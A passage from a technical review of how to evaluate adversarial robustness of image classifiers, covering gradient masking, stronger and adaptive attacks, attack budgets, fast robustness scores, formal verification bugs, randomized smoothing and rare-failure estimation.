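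With gradient masking, the misclassifications still exist, but the attack can't find them, so the model gets a high score. Athalye et al. examined nine defences from a 2018 conference, excluding those with proofs. Seven relied on gradient masking. New attacks overcame six of the seven completely and the other partly.

Masking can also happen by accident. PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, and that gradient is roughly proportional to the probability the model gives to wrong classes. If the correct class's score is 20 above the others, that probability is about $e^{-20}$, or two billionths. Rounding errors can easily swamp a gradient that small, so an overconfident model may look robust for purely numerical reasons.

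If a black-box search that uses only the model's scores breaks many more images than PGD does, PGD has missed real failures, because either the gradients are misleading or the attack code has a bug. Someone with the weights can also run every black-box attack, so the best white-box test finds at least as many failures as any black-box test.

Andriushchenko and colleagues found a striking case in networks trained with clean logit pairing. They also tested logit squeezing, which discourages large scores. The table shows accuracy after each attack, with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. "Many restarts" means 10,000 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10.

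| Model | PGD, one run | PGD, many restarts | Square Attack | SignHunter | Bandits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit pairing, MNIST | 62.4% | 4.1% | 6.1% | 62.1% | 33.3% |
| Logit squeezing, MNIST | 70.6% | 5.0% | 2.6% | 65.7% | 37.3% |
| Logit pairing, CIFAR-10 | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Logit squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 7.2% | 13.2% | 27.7% |

On the MNIST logit-pairing model, a tester who ran PGD once would have reported a robust accuracy of 62.4%, when the true figure was at most 4.1%. A single run of Square Attack, with up to 20,000 queries per image, gets within two points of 4.1%. If each PGD run took 40 steps, 10,000 restarts would take 400,000 forward passes and 400,000 backward passes per image.

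Restarts help when only a few starting points lead to a failure. If one start in 1,000 does, a single run misses the failure 99.9% of the time, while 10,000 runs almost always find it. But even many restarts can miss failures that another attack finds. In the ℓ2 comparison on MNIST, PGD with 100 restarts left 36.0% of images correctly classified at a limit of 2.5, while Square Attack left 2.4%.

The size of the gap matters too. On another MNIST model, trained with a method called TRADES, Square Attack reduced robust accuracy to 92.58%, slightly below the best white-box result of 93.33%. But Square Attack had 50 runs of 20,000 queries per image, and that effort alone could explain a gap of less than one percentage point, so the gap is not enough to diagnose masking.

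### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients:

- A single-step attack such as FGSM beats an iterative one such as PGD. Extra steps should help, so the iterative attack has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images. Without a limit, the attack could replace any image with one from another class.
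- Random sampling inside the limit finds failures where the gradient attack finds none. They suggest 100,000 draws or more.
- A much larger perturbation limit barely raises the success rate.

The tester would need to draw separate random samples within the search limit for the random-sampling test, because even the weakest noise in the noise sweep is more than five times that limit. The query-limited search can serve as the black-box comparison, and its list of failures makes that comparison much more useful.

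Skipping the images on which the screen already found a failure saves computation, but those are the only images known to have one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tester runs PGD against the retrained classifier on all 200 images, at the same limit.

| | PGD breaks it | PGD fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search broke it | 35 | 23 | 58 |
| Image survived the search | 5 | 137 | 142 |
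| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

PGD found five new failures, which lowers the surviving fraction to 68.5%. But it missed 23 of the 58 failures the tester had already found, or about 40%. Its failure to break the remaining 137 images is therefore weak evidence that the model is robust on them, especially since they are probably harder to break. The tester should fix the attack before running it any further.

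The 23 images that PGD missed are a good place to start. For each one, the tester can compare the margin at PGD's final image with the margin at the perturbed image the search found. If PGD stopped at a high positive margin even though there was a negative margin within the limit, the optimisation got stuck. Another quick check is to start PGD very close to the known failure. If PGD moves away from it, the gradient or the loss is probably wrong.

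### A defence that shows none of the signs

The absence of the five signs is weak evidence that a model is sound. Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs might not cover every case, but later papers began to treat the absence of the signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, offer Parametric Noise Injection as a counterexample. This defence adds random noise inside the network and learns the strength of that noise during adversarial training.

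Noise gives PGD a slightly different gradient on each call. The remedy is *expectation over transformation* (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws before taking a step. If $z_1,\dots,z_T$ are draws of the model's internal noise and $\mathcal L$ is the loss, the attack uses

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_x \mathcal L\big(f(x,z_t),y\big).$$

Popovic and his co-authors trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the injected noise. They attacked it with ten steps of PGD and five restarts, at an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. The network without injected noise kept an accuracy of 50.9%, and five versions of the defence kept between 55.1% and 63.4%. When the attack averaged 25 gradients per step, the accuracy of the five defended networks fell to between 42.6% and 48.0%, below that of the network without the defence.

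So the defence fails in the sense that it makes the network slightly less robust than adversarial training alone, though the network keeps some robustness. Results on a vision transformer were similar, with accuracies of 30.0–31.1% under ordinary PGD and 25.9–26.1% with averaging, compared with 27.2% for the undefended transformer. Popovic and colleagues did not rerun the five-sign checklist, and relied on the paper that introduced the defence for the claim that it shows none of the signs. Their main result doesn't depend on that claim, because the drop under averaging is direct evidence of masking.

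With ten steps, five restarts and 25 draws, the averaging raises the number of gradient calculations per image from 50 to 1,250. The query-limited search already requires sending the same image 20 times, and a tester can use those results to decide whether the averaging is needed. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist, but say the checklist may still miss some cases.

### A weaker black-box attack proves little

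A black-box attack breaking fewer images than PGD does not establish that the gradients are sound and the robustness genuine, although people also use the comparison this way. On the CIFAR-10 logit-squeezing model, the black-box attack Bandits left 27.7% of images correctly classified and a single PGD run left 27.0%, but PGD with 100 restarts left 1.7%.

The inference requires a strong black-box attack, because otherwise the result only shows that both attacks were poor. The black-box attack should also fail for different reasons than the white-box attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that gradient masking can affect black-box attacks that estimate gradients from score differences, since they approximate the same misleading gradient. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it provides a more independent check.

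In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) ran this check in both directions. A kernel machine classifies an image by a weighted comparison with its training images. A random-feature classifier approximates those comparisons with a set of random functions, which is faster on large data sets. The researchers attacked both with PGD and with SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates a gradient by nudging all the input numbers at once.

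SPSA reduced the accuracy of one type, the Laplacian random-feature classifiers, substantially below the white-box result. That is good evidence of masking, and Yadav and colleagues warn readers not to take the white-box figures for these models at face value. Their explanation is that many of the random functions in these classifiers oscillate very quickly, so the exact gradient describes a tiny ripple rather than the overall slope. SPSA measures the change across a wider step, which probably smooths out the ripples.

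For the Gaussian version, SPSA consistently broke fewer images than PGD, and the paper concludes that there is no masking. That may well be right, but the evidence is much weaker. SPSA still estimates a slope, and the white-box tests used only ordinary PGD and one of AutoAttack's four attacks, with the cross-entropy loss throughout. Some of the results are also surprising enough to need a stronger check. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, a Gaussian kernel model with no adversarial training kept 73.4% accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 40/255, while an adversarially trained convolutional network kept 28.0%. Running Square Attack on a few hundred images would take little compute and would test whether the lead is real.

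### What AutoAttack adds

AutoAttack is designed to remove the choices that lead to a weak gradient attack. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses cross-entropy, and the other a ratio of score differences. This ratio stays the same if all the model's scores are multiplied by 100, so overconfidence can't shrink its gradient the way it can with cross-entropy. The third attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary, looks for the closest point on the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, gives some protection against gradient masking.

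Talluri cites the original AutoAttack evaluation, which tested more than 50 published defences and found lower robust accuracy than published for all but one, often by more than ten percentage points. A tester who has the model's weights should therefore use AutoAttack as the default second stage for deterministic image classifiers.

The number of passes it needs depends heavily on the model, because it stops working on an image as soon as one attack succeeds. Scionis and colleagues recorded an average of 192 passes per image on a CIFAR-10 model with no ℓ∞ robustness, and 6,691 on one that kept 67.8% accuracy. The 7,566 passes quoted earlier are the highest average for any of their models. An image on which all four attacks fail takes nearly 10,000.

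When the weights are already available, the invented screen saves little or no computation on the worst models, because its noise sweep takes 900 queries per image, several times what AutoAttack needs to expose a completely fragile model. The screen can still save computation on models with middling robustness that fall short of a requirement, and the black-box failures it finds remain useful for checking the gradients. It also needs no working gradient code, which can take an engineer days to write for a system with several preprocessing steps.

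### Attacks written for one defence

AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, and a defence can withstand all of them without being robust. Talluri's review cites an attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences and was designed for models in which one part of the loss dominates the gradient. The review also cites work on diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to clean an input before classification. Earlier tests had calculated the gradient through the generator incorrectly and drawn too few random samples. Correcting both errors greatly reduced the measured robustness.

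An *adaptive attack* starts from how the defence works. Suppose a preprocessor $g$ cleans the image and a classifier $f$ labels the result. If $g$ involves rounding or some other step without a useful derivative, the attack can use the fact that $g(x)$ is close to $x$. Athalye and colleagues run the image through both parts as usual, then pretend on the backward pass that $g$ returned its input unchanged:

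$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x}\approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

They call this *backward pass differentiable approximation*. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps, but the errors tend to average out. The forward pass must still use the real preprocessor. When they used the approximation in the forward pass too, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

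Some preprocessors run an optimisation loop that moves the image toward a set of "natural" images. The exact gradient through the loop may exist but be too small or too large to use. If a function $h$ produces images that the preprocessor $g$ leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z))=h(z)$, the attack can search over $z$ instead of pixels and avoid differentiating through the loop.

A white-box follow-up requires knowing what the defence does, so the tester should ask for the preprocessing code and a description of the defence along with the weights. The attack must also respect the original perturbation limit. Athalye and colleagues point out that it is often easy to make a model fail with barely visible changes that exceed the claimed limit, but such failures don't show that the claim is wrong.

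### Attack sets with a fixed budget

A tester who can't run AutoAttack in full needs to know which attacks to drop. Scionis and colleagues built sets of gradient attacks for total budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. These attacks search for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, so they produce a complete curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size instead of a result at a single limit.

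The researchers built each set by starting with no attacks and adding, at each step, the attack or extra running time that brought the curve closest to the best result of the whole pool for each pass used. They chose the sets on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others. Since each larger set contains the smaller one, a tester can start with 4,000 passes and continue the same run later.

The sets did well over the complete curve on the 13 held-out defences. The table shows the number of defences on which each set matched or beat AutoAttack.

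| Norm | 4,000 passes, whole curve | 12,000 passes, whole curve | 12,000 passes, standard limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 9 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

At the standard ℓ2 limits, the largest set gave a robust accuracy averaging 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack's, and the biggest difference was 4.8 points. At the standard ℓ∞ limits, AutoAttack was better by an average of 0.2 points. The set with 4,000 passes would therefore be a sensible follow-up for the ℓ2 claim in the invented screen, but there is less reason to switch from AutoAttack for an ℓ∞ claim.

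All the attacks in the pool need gradients, and Scionis and colleagues say the sets can't faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients. Their quality measure doesn't reveal this problem, because it compares each set with the best result from the same pool. If masking defeats every attack, a set can score close to 100% while missing nearly all the failures. A tester should therefore add Square Attack, or at least check the set against the failures found in the screen.

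The curves also show how much a ranking depends on the chosen limit. Scionis and colleagues ranked the models with AutoAttack at ten perturbation sizes. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places, and under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. At an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 model kept 71.1% accuracy and another 58.9%, but the second was more accurate at larger limits and slightly ahead over the whole curve.

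Some of those changes in ranking are probably unimportant. At very large perturbation limits, nearly every model fails on most images, so tiny differences can change the order. The tester should concentrate on the range of sizes that the claim covers or could plausibly extend to. The ranking also depends on the norm. The CIFAR-10 model that came first under ℓ∞ was in the bottom half under the three other norms, including ℓ0, which limits how many input values may change. AutoAttack doesn't cover ℓ0.

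Scionis and colleagues suggest a shortcut for comparing a new defence with an established one. The tester runs 4,000 passes on the new defence and compares its curve with the established defence's curve after 12,000. If the new curve is already lower everywhere, the tester can reject the new defence without running more passes, because they can only lower its curve further.

This assumes that the older model's curve is accurate, but that curve is also an upper bound. If the older model has masked gradients, its true robustness could be far lower than the newer model's. The shortcut is therefore safe for deciding whether a new model beats a recorded score, but not for proving which model is more robust.

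### Fast scores as a gate

A score that predicted robustness without any attack would make the choice much easier. The Robustness Diagnostic Index in Talluri's Auto-ART is meant to do this. Its reported rank agreement with AutoAttack is 0.82, based on ten CIFAR-10 models. Auto-ART runs a separate check for masked gradients alongside the index.

The idea comes from *RDI* (2025), which calls its version the Robustness Difference Index. It takes the features from the network's penultimate layer for ordinary test images and groups them by predicted class. Let $D_{\text{intra}}$ be the average distance from an image's features to the centre of its class, and $D_{\text{inter}}$ the average distance from the class centres to their common centre. The index is

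$$\mathrm{RDI}=\frac{D_{\text{inter}}-D_{\text{intra}}}{\max(D_{\text{inter}},D_{\text{intra}})}.$$

Tight, well-separated classes give a value near 1. The reasoning is that images in such a model lie farther from the decision boundary, so an attack needs a larger perturbation.

Auto-ART's formula is different: it measures the distance between pairs of class centres, divides by that distance, and sets negative values to zero. Suppose a model has two classes whose centres are 2 apart, and features lie 1.1 from their own centre on average. The original index is (1 − 1.1)/1.1, or about −0.09. Auto-ART's is (2 − 1.1)/2 = 0.45, which it describes as moderate robustness. Evidence for one version therefore doesn't necessarily support the other.

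*RDI* covers a vision transformer, speech-recognition models and adversarially trained models, although Talluri writes that the index had been validated only on convolutional networks. But its reference attacks are weak. On CIFAR-10, they include ten steps of PGD and 200 iterations of Square Attack, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, about three times the usual one. A strong correlation with such short attacks doesn't show that the index agrees with thorough ones.

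Talluri's own evidence is thin. Nine of his ten models have robust accuracies between 60% and 71%, and the tenth has 43%, so he did not test whether the index can identify a model with no robustness. The index and accuracy values he lists for the ten models give a rank agreement of 0.87, not 0.82, while his ablation gives 0.78 for the index alone. He also tuned the thresholds on the same leaderboard.

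The index is certainly fast, but the claimed thirtyfold saving in computation is also unclear. *RDI* states it relative to a PGD-based test. Talluri applies the same ratio to AutoAttack, assuming that AutoAttack takes 360 seconds, but his runtime table lists 5,420 seconds for AutoAttack on the largest model and 11.8 for the index, a ratio of about 460.

The masking check has a more basic problem. Its main signal flags a model when the average size of the loss gradient is *above* a threshold. A defence that rounds its input has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so this signal would miss one of the best-known kinds of masking. Auto-ART also describes a rule that requires two of three signals, but it would probably miss this defence too, because another of the signals is how much the gradient changes under noise, and a gradient that is always zero doesn't change. The reported detection rate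 of 92% comes from 12 known cases that Talluri also used to choose the threshold.

Even with a perfect correlation on today's models, the index could miss a vulnerability in another model, because both versions depend only on the features of unperturbed images. If someone altered a model so that it misclassified a point close to each test image, its index would not change. A fast score is a reasonable way to decide which of 50 similar models to attack first, but a high score doesn't justify skipping the attack.

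### How many fragile models pass

A model is fragile here if its true robust accuracy is below the requirement, and sound otherwise. Any screen will pass some fragile models, and their share of the models that pass depends on how common they were in the batch tested. The table shows this for two invented batches of 1,000 models, using a hypothetical screen that catches 80% of fragile models and clears 95% of sound ones.

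| | 20% fragile at the start | 60% fragile at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile models that pass | 40 of 200 | 120 of 600 |
| Sound models that pass | 760 of 800 | 380 of 400 |
| All passes | 800 | 500 |
| Fragile share of passes | 5% | 24% |

The screen and its error rates are the same in both batches, yet a pass in the second batch is almost five times as likely to be wrong. In general, if a share $b$ of the models is fragile, the screen catches a fraction $c$ of those, and it clears a fraction $s$ of the sound ones, then

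$$P(\text{fragile}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{(1-c)\,b}{(1-c)\,b+s\,(1-b)}.$$

If the tester rejects a model only when its 95% upper limit falls below the requirement, the screen will pass a sound model at least 95% of the time, whatever search it uses. There is no similar guarantee that the screen will catch 80% of fragile models, because that rate depends on how many failures the search misses. If it caught only 40%, the fragile share of passes would be about 14% in the first batch and 49% in the second.

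The starting share is also a judgement. For a new defence with no independent testing, the 2018 case study suggests that it could be high, since seven of the nine defences relied on spoiled gradients. If seven in nine models were fragile and the original error rates applied, 42% of the models that passed would be fragile. A new defence should therefore go on to AutoAttack and an adaptive attack however well it did in the screen. For a routine update to a model that has already withstood both, a lower starting share is reasonable, and a pass may justify waiting for the next scheduled full test.

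### Getting access to the weights

An outside auditor often can't choose a white-box follow-up, because the developer only lets them query the model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this restriction limits what an audit can establish. With the weights, activations and gradients, an auditor can run stronger attacks, examine how a model reaches its answers, and fine-tune it to see what it can be made to do. They also want auditors to see training methods, data and internal test results, and to state in their reports what access they had.

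On the adversarially trained ResNet-50 described earlier, an auditor who could run only the 1,000-query Square Attack would have missed more than half of the failures that AutoAttack found.

Developers have reasonable objections to white-box testing. Weights are valuable and easy to copy, so every extra person with access adds a risk of theft. A company that builds on another firm's model may not have the weights to share. White-box testing also takes specialists and computing time, and the masking cases show that a poor gradient attack can make a model look more robust than a good black-box attack would. If the claim covers only outsiders with 1,000 queries, failures that can only be found with gradients may be irrelevant to it.

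Casper and his co-authors propose technical, physical and legal safeguards to reduce the security risk. For example, an auditor might work on the developer's premises or send attack code for the developer to run. If the developer runs the code and reports failures, the auditor can confirm each one with two queries through the ordinary interface. A report that the attack found nothing is harder to check. The auditor can include images for which the black-box screen has already found successful attacks, without saying which they are. If the developer's run finds no successful attack for most of those images, something is wrong with the attack or the way it was run.

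## Why a passed screen is not a certificate

Even a search far stronger than the screen can miss misclassifications. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *SoundnessBench* by planting some. They trained 26 small networks to give a wrong answer at one chosen point near each of several inputs, and to resist attacks everywhere else nearby. They then attacked the networks with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. Neither attack found a misclassification for 206 of the inputs, although each had one within the limit.

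The planted errors were hard to find because tiny changes to the input removed them. In the two networks where the researchers measured this, a shift of less than 0.001 per input number was enough, on average, to restore the right answer. The networks are artificial, with inputs of only 10 to 75 numbers, so they don't show how often ordinary training leaves errors like these. But a tester could have accurately reported that thorough attacks had failed on those 206 inputs, even though the networks were not robust there.

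A certificate has to cover inputs that nobody tried. Three kinds of guarantee do so, and they cover different things.

| Guarantee | Classifier it covers | What it establishes | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | The network itself | No allowed perturbation changes the decision | Faults in the verification tool, rounding in the deployed software |
| Statistical bound | The deployed model | Perturbations drawn from a stated distribution cause errors at no more than a stated rate | Errors rarer than that rate, an unlucky sample |
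| Randomised smoothing | A new classifier that votes over noisy copies of the input | No perturbation within a computed radius changes the vote | An unlucky sample |

### Proofs that cover every allowed change

*Formal verification* uses the network's weights to prove that the margin stays positive over the whole allowed region:

$$L(x')>0\quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon.$$

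A verifier can't try the inputs one at a time, so it calculates a lower bound on the margin for a whole region at once. A toy model with a single input number shows how. Suppose $x$ can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and the margin is

$$L(x)=0.55-x+\max(0,\,x-0.5).$$

If the verifier bounds each term separately, $-x$ is at least −0.6 and the last term is at least 0, so the margin is at least −0.05. A negative lower bound doesn't show whether the margin is always positive, so the verifier splits the range at 0.5. Below 0.5, the last term is zero and the margin is $0.55-x$, which is at least 0.05. Above 0.5, the last term is $x-0.5$, so the $x$ terms cancel and the margin is exactly 0.05. The margin is positive in both parts, so the model is correct on the entire range, including infinitely many values that nobody tested.

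Real networks contain thousands of terms like the last one. Each may need its own split, and each split can double the number of cases, so verifiers run with a time limit. A verifier that runs out of time has neither proved the claim nor found a failure.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools still combine these two steps, bounding and splitting, and run them on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. One benchmark has 60 image problems, ten for each of six networks whose training was meant to make proofs easier. Three of the ten problems for each network are ones that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds.

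A proof must also use the same norm as the claim. The competition's robustness problems mostly use ℓ∞ limits, or boxes, while the claim about the invented classifier has an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. A proof at 2/255 in ℓ∞ would cover only some of the perturbations in that claim, because an ℓ2 perturbation can change a single value by the full 0.5. A box big enough to contain every allowed ℓ2 perturbation would let all 3,072 values change by 0.5 at once, and no useful classifier could pass.

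Proofs, where feasible, supply the lower bound on robust accuracy that the screen lacks. If a verifier that handles the ℓ2 limit proved 50 (an invented figure) of the 142 surviving images robust, robust accuracy on the 200 tested images would be at least 25%, from the proofs, and at most 71%, from the search.

### Faults in verification tools

Verifiers are complicated programs and sometimes report a proof that doesn't exist. SoundnessBench was built to detect this error, using 206 inputs on which any "verified" answer must be wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers and found that three gave false "verified" answers.

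With one of their two splitting strategies, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT falsely verified the same ten inputs, all on networks with an average-pooling layer, which replaces small patches of the image with their averages. Both tools used the same library to calculate bounds. The library treated the distance between neighbouring patches as equal to the patch width, and gave wrong bounds without warning when it wasn't. The developers fixed the bug once they had the test cases. Until then, comparing the two tools' results on these inputs would not have revealed the errors.

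The 2023 version of a third tool, Marabou, falsely verified 29 inputs on three networks. Its developers suspect that its connection to an outside optimisation program caused the errors, but nobody has established this. The same version had reported proofs for every problem in a vision-transformer benchmark at that year's competition, and those results were later found to be unsound. The fourth verifier, PyRAT, produced no false verifications, and neither did the 2024 version of Marabou. Most of the networks had no false verifications from any tool.

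The competition has since tightened its checks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a version of SoundnessBench in which every problem has a counterexample. In 2026, tools lost 150 points for a wrong answer and earned 10 for a right one. Eight of the 13 tools still had at least one result listed as incorrect, from one for α,β-CROWN to 955 for Agate, which its developer describes as a work in progress. The counts include counterexamples that a tool claimed but didn't supply, so they aren't all false proofs.

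A record with no false proofs is also limited evidence. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a counterexample only if it checks out, so a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues name a longer-term goal of requiring tools to output proofs that a separate program could check.

Many verifiers reason about exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds at every step, so the two can disagree very close to a decision boundary. The 2026 rules fix one software version for checking counterexamples, which makes the verdicts repeatable but doesn't guarantee that they hold on every machine.

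A tester can use the failures found by the screen to check a verifier, which should never report a proof for a region that contains a known failure. Many verifiers start with a quick attack that would probably find the same failure and end the run before the proof code is tested, so the tester should turn that stage off.

### Black-box access is not the obstacle

A certificate doesn't always require access to the model's weights. For example, if a greyscale image has three pixels with 256 levels each, and none is close to black or white, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets each pixel take 17 values. That gives 17³ = 4,913 allowed images. A tester who sends all of them to a deterministic classifier and gets the right label every time has proved that the classifier is robust on that image within that limit.

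A query-limited screen can test only a tiny fraction of the allowed images. Changing each of the 3,072 values in the invented classifier's input by at most one level, up or down, gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.22, well inside the limit of 0.5. These changes alone produce more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images. After any feasible number of queries, a second classifier could exist that gives the same answer to every query but misclassifies an image that nobody tested.

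To draw conclusions about inputs that weren't queried, the tester must know something about how the classifier behaves between queries. If the margin provably can't change by more than $K$ per unit of distance, one query that returns a margin of $L$ certifies a radius of $L/K$. But finding a useful $K$ normally requires access to the weights, and for large networks the provable bounds tend to be so loose that the certified radius is tiny. The alternative is to design a classifier so that its behaviour between queries is known.

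### A certificate for a classifier that votes

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, wrap any classifier $f$ in a vote. The new classifier $g$ adds Gaussian noise $z$ to the input many times and returns the class that $f$ chooses most often:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c P\big(f(x+z)=c\big),\qquad z\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose $f$ gives the correct class to a share $p$ of the noisy copies of $x$, with $p$ above one half. An attacker who adds $\delta$ to the image shifts every noisy copy by $\delta$. The vote changes only if the correct class loses its majority, so we need to know how many votes a shift of a given length can take from it.

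The wrong answers make up a share $1-p$ of the original cloud, and nobody knows where they are. They do the most damage if they lie where the shift raises the probability most. For Gaussian noise, the ratio of the shifted density to the original one grows steadily in the direction of $\delta$ and stays constant in every direction at right angles to it. The worst arrangement is therefore a half-space that faces the attacker, with its boundary at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. The shift brings the centre of the cloud closer to that boundary by $\|\delta\|_2$, which leaves the correct class with a share of

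$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

This is above one half as long as the expression in the large brackets is positive. The vote therefore can't change within a radius of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The noise sweep's distance estimate uses the same formula, but it assumes that the model's error region is a half-space. Here the half-space is the worst case over all possible models, so the result holds for an error region of any shape. With two classes, no larger radius can be proved from $p$ alone.

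Suppose none of the 300 noisy versions of one image in the invented screen caused an error at σ = 0.25. By the zero-failure bound, $p$ is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58, which exceeds the limit of 0.5. Clipping and rounding don't invalidate this radius, because they can count as part of $f$, provided the voting classifier also clips and rounds its noisy inputs.

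That certificate covers the voting classifier on this one image. The deployed classifier, which classifies each input only once, can still be wrong well within 0.58 of the image. For example, it is wrong at the centre of the small ball of errors from the noise-sweep section, which has a radius of 0.1 and is centred 0.3 from the image. Given the same input, the voting classifier returns the right answer because it classifies noisy copies, which land about 14 away and practically never fall inside the ball.

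The margin over 0.5 also disappears under stricter confidence requirements. At 99.9% confidence instead of 95%, the same 300 clean draws support a radius just under 0.5. For a statement about all 200 images together at 95% confidence, the radius would be 0.48 even if every image's draws were all clean.

**The full protocol.** Cohen and colleagues use far more draws:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common answer as the candidate class.
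2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Calculate a one-sided lower limit for $p$ with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, report the class and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

Using separate samples prevents one lucky batch from both determining the class and providing the evidence for it. The invented example can skip the step of choosing a class, because the tester fixed it in advance as the correct label.

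Certifying one image with 100,000 draws took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Certifying 200 images needs about 20 million queries, a hundred times the search budget of the invented screen, and would cost around $48,000 at the price per query in the example by Ilyas and colleagues. The extra draws increase the certified radius slowly. With σ = 0.25 and no errors, going from 300 draws to 100,000 raises it from 0.50 to 0.95 at the same confidence. The extra draws matter more for images with some errors, where a small sample leaves $p$ very uncertain.

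Deploying the vote has its own drawbacks. With 100 noisy copies per prediction, an ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per image and abstained on 12% of them. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also push the vote close to a tie to force it to abstain. And the base classifier has to classify very noisy images, which reduces its accuracy. The best 2019 ImageNet model for a radius of 0.5 labelled 67% of images correctly and had a certificate for 49%. For a radius of 3, the figures were 44% and 12%. These results illustrate the trade-off, but later training methods have improved on them.

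### Estimating very rare failure rates

Developers who don't want to deploy a model that votes can still estimate how often random perturbations make their existing model fail. Counting errors takes many samples when the failure rate is tiny. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, instead use *multilevel splitting*, which breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. This method needs the margin, which shows how close a perturbation came to causing an error even when the label stayed correct.

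1. Draw, say, 10,000 random perturbations from the chosen distribution and record the margins.
2. Find the threshold that the lowest 10% of margins fall below. Keep those perturbations and discard the rest.
3. Copy the kept ones at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its margin back above the threshold. This spreads the copies out over the region below it.
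5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches zero, where the errors begin, and multiply the shares from all the rounds.

If each of eight rounds keeps 10% of the perturbations, and 40% of the perturbations in the final round cause errors, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁸ × 0.4, or 4 in a billion. Simple counting would take about 250 million draws, on average, to find one error.

Webb and colleagues checked the method on 500 properties of a very small collision-detection network that formal verification had already settled. The method found a counterexample for all 172 properties that had one, and reported zero for the other 328. Simple sampling with ten billion draws per property missed eight of the rarest. This is a strong result for a method that needs no weights, but the method uses many queries. A single round with 10,000 perturbations and 1,000 steps for each takes ten million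 queries, 50 times the total search budget of the invented screen.

If the model has no errors in the region, the threshold approaches zero but never reaches it. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, and report a failure rate of zero. In one experiment the minimum was about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. The reported zero means only that the estimate fell below the minimum. It is not an upper confidence limit on the true rate, because the random steps may have missed a separate pocket of errors. Cohen and colleagues decided against using the technique because it appeared to lack such a formal guarantee.

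Even if the true error rate were below 10⁻¹⁰⁹, there could still be inputs that an attacker could exploit. The hypothetical ball of errors fills about 10⁻²¹⁴⁷ of the allowed region, and an attacker needs only one input inside it. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend the method mainly for failures that arise by chance or for networks too large to verify.

### What papers mean by "certified"

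Several papers use "certify" or "verify" for bounds on how often a model fails on random draws. *PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) calls a model *deterministically* robust on an image if it labels every allowed version of the image correctly. The model is *probabilistically* robust if, with a confidence of at least $1-\delta$, the share of allowed versions it mislabels is below a tolerated rate $\tau$. The paper describes the two as equivalent when $\tau=0$, but no finite number of correctly labelled draws can bring the upper limit on that share down to zero.

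PRoA's practical advantage is that the tester can keep drawing samples until the answer is clear, which would invalidate the noise sweep's fixed-sample formulas. When failures are rare, this freedom requires many more draws. By PRoA's formula, 300 draws leave a margin of error of more than 13 percentage points at 95% confidence, and reducing it to one point takes around 60,000. If the tester instead decides on 300 draws in advance and sees no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 1%.

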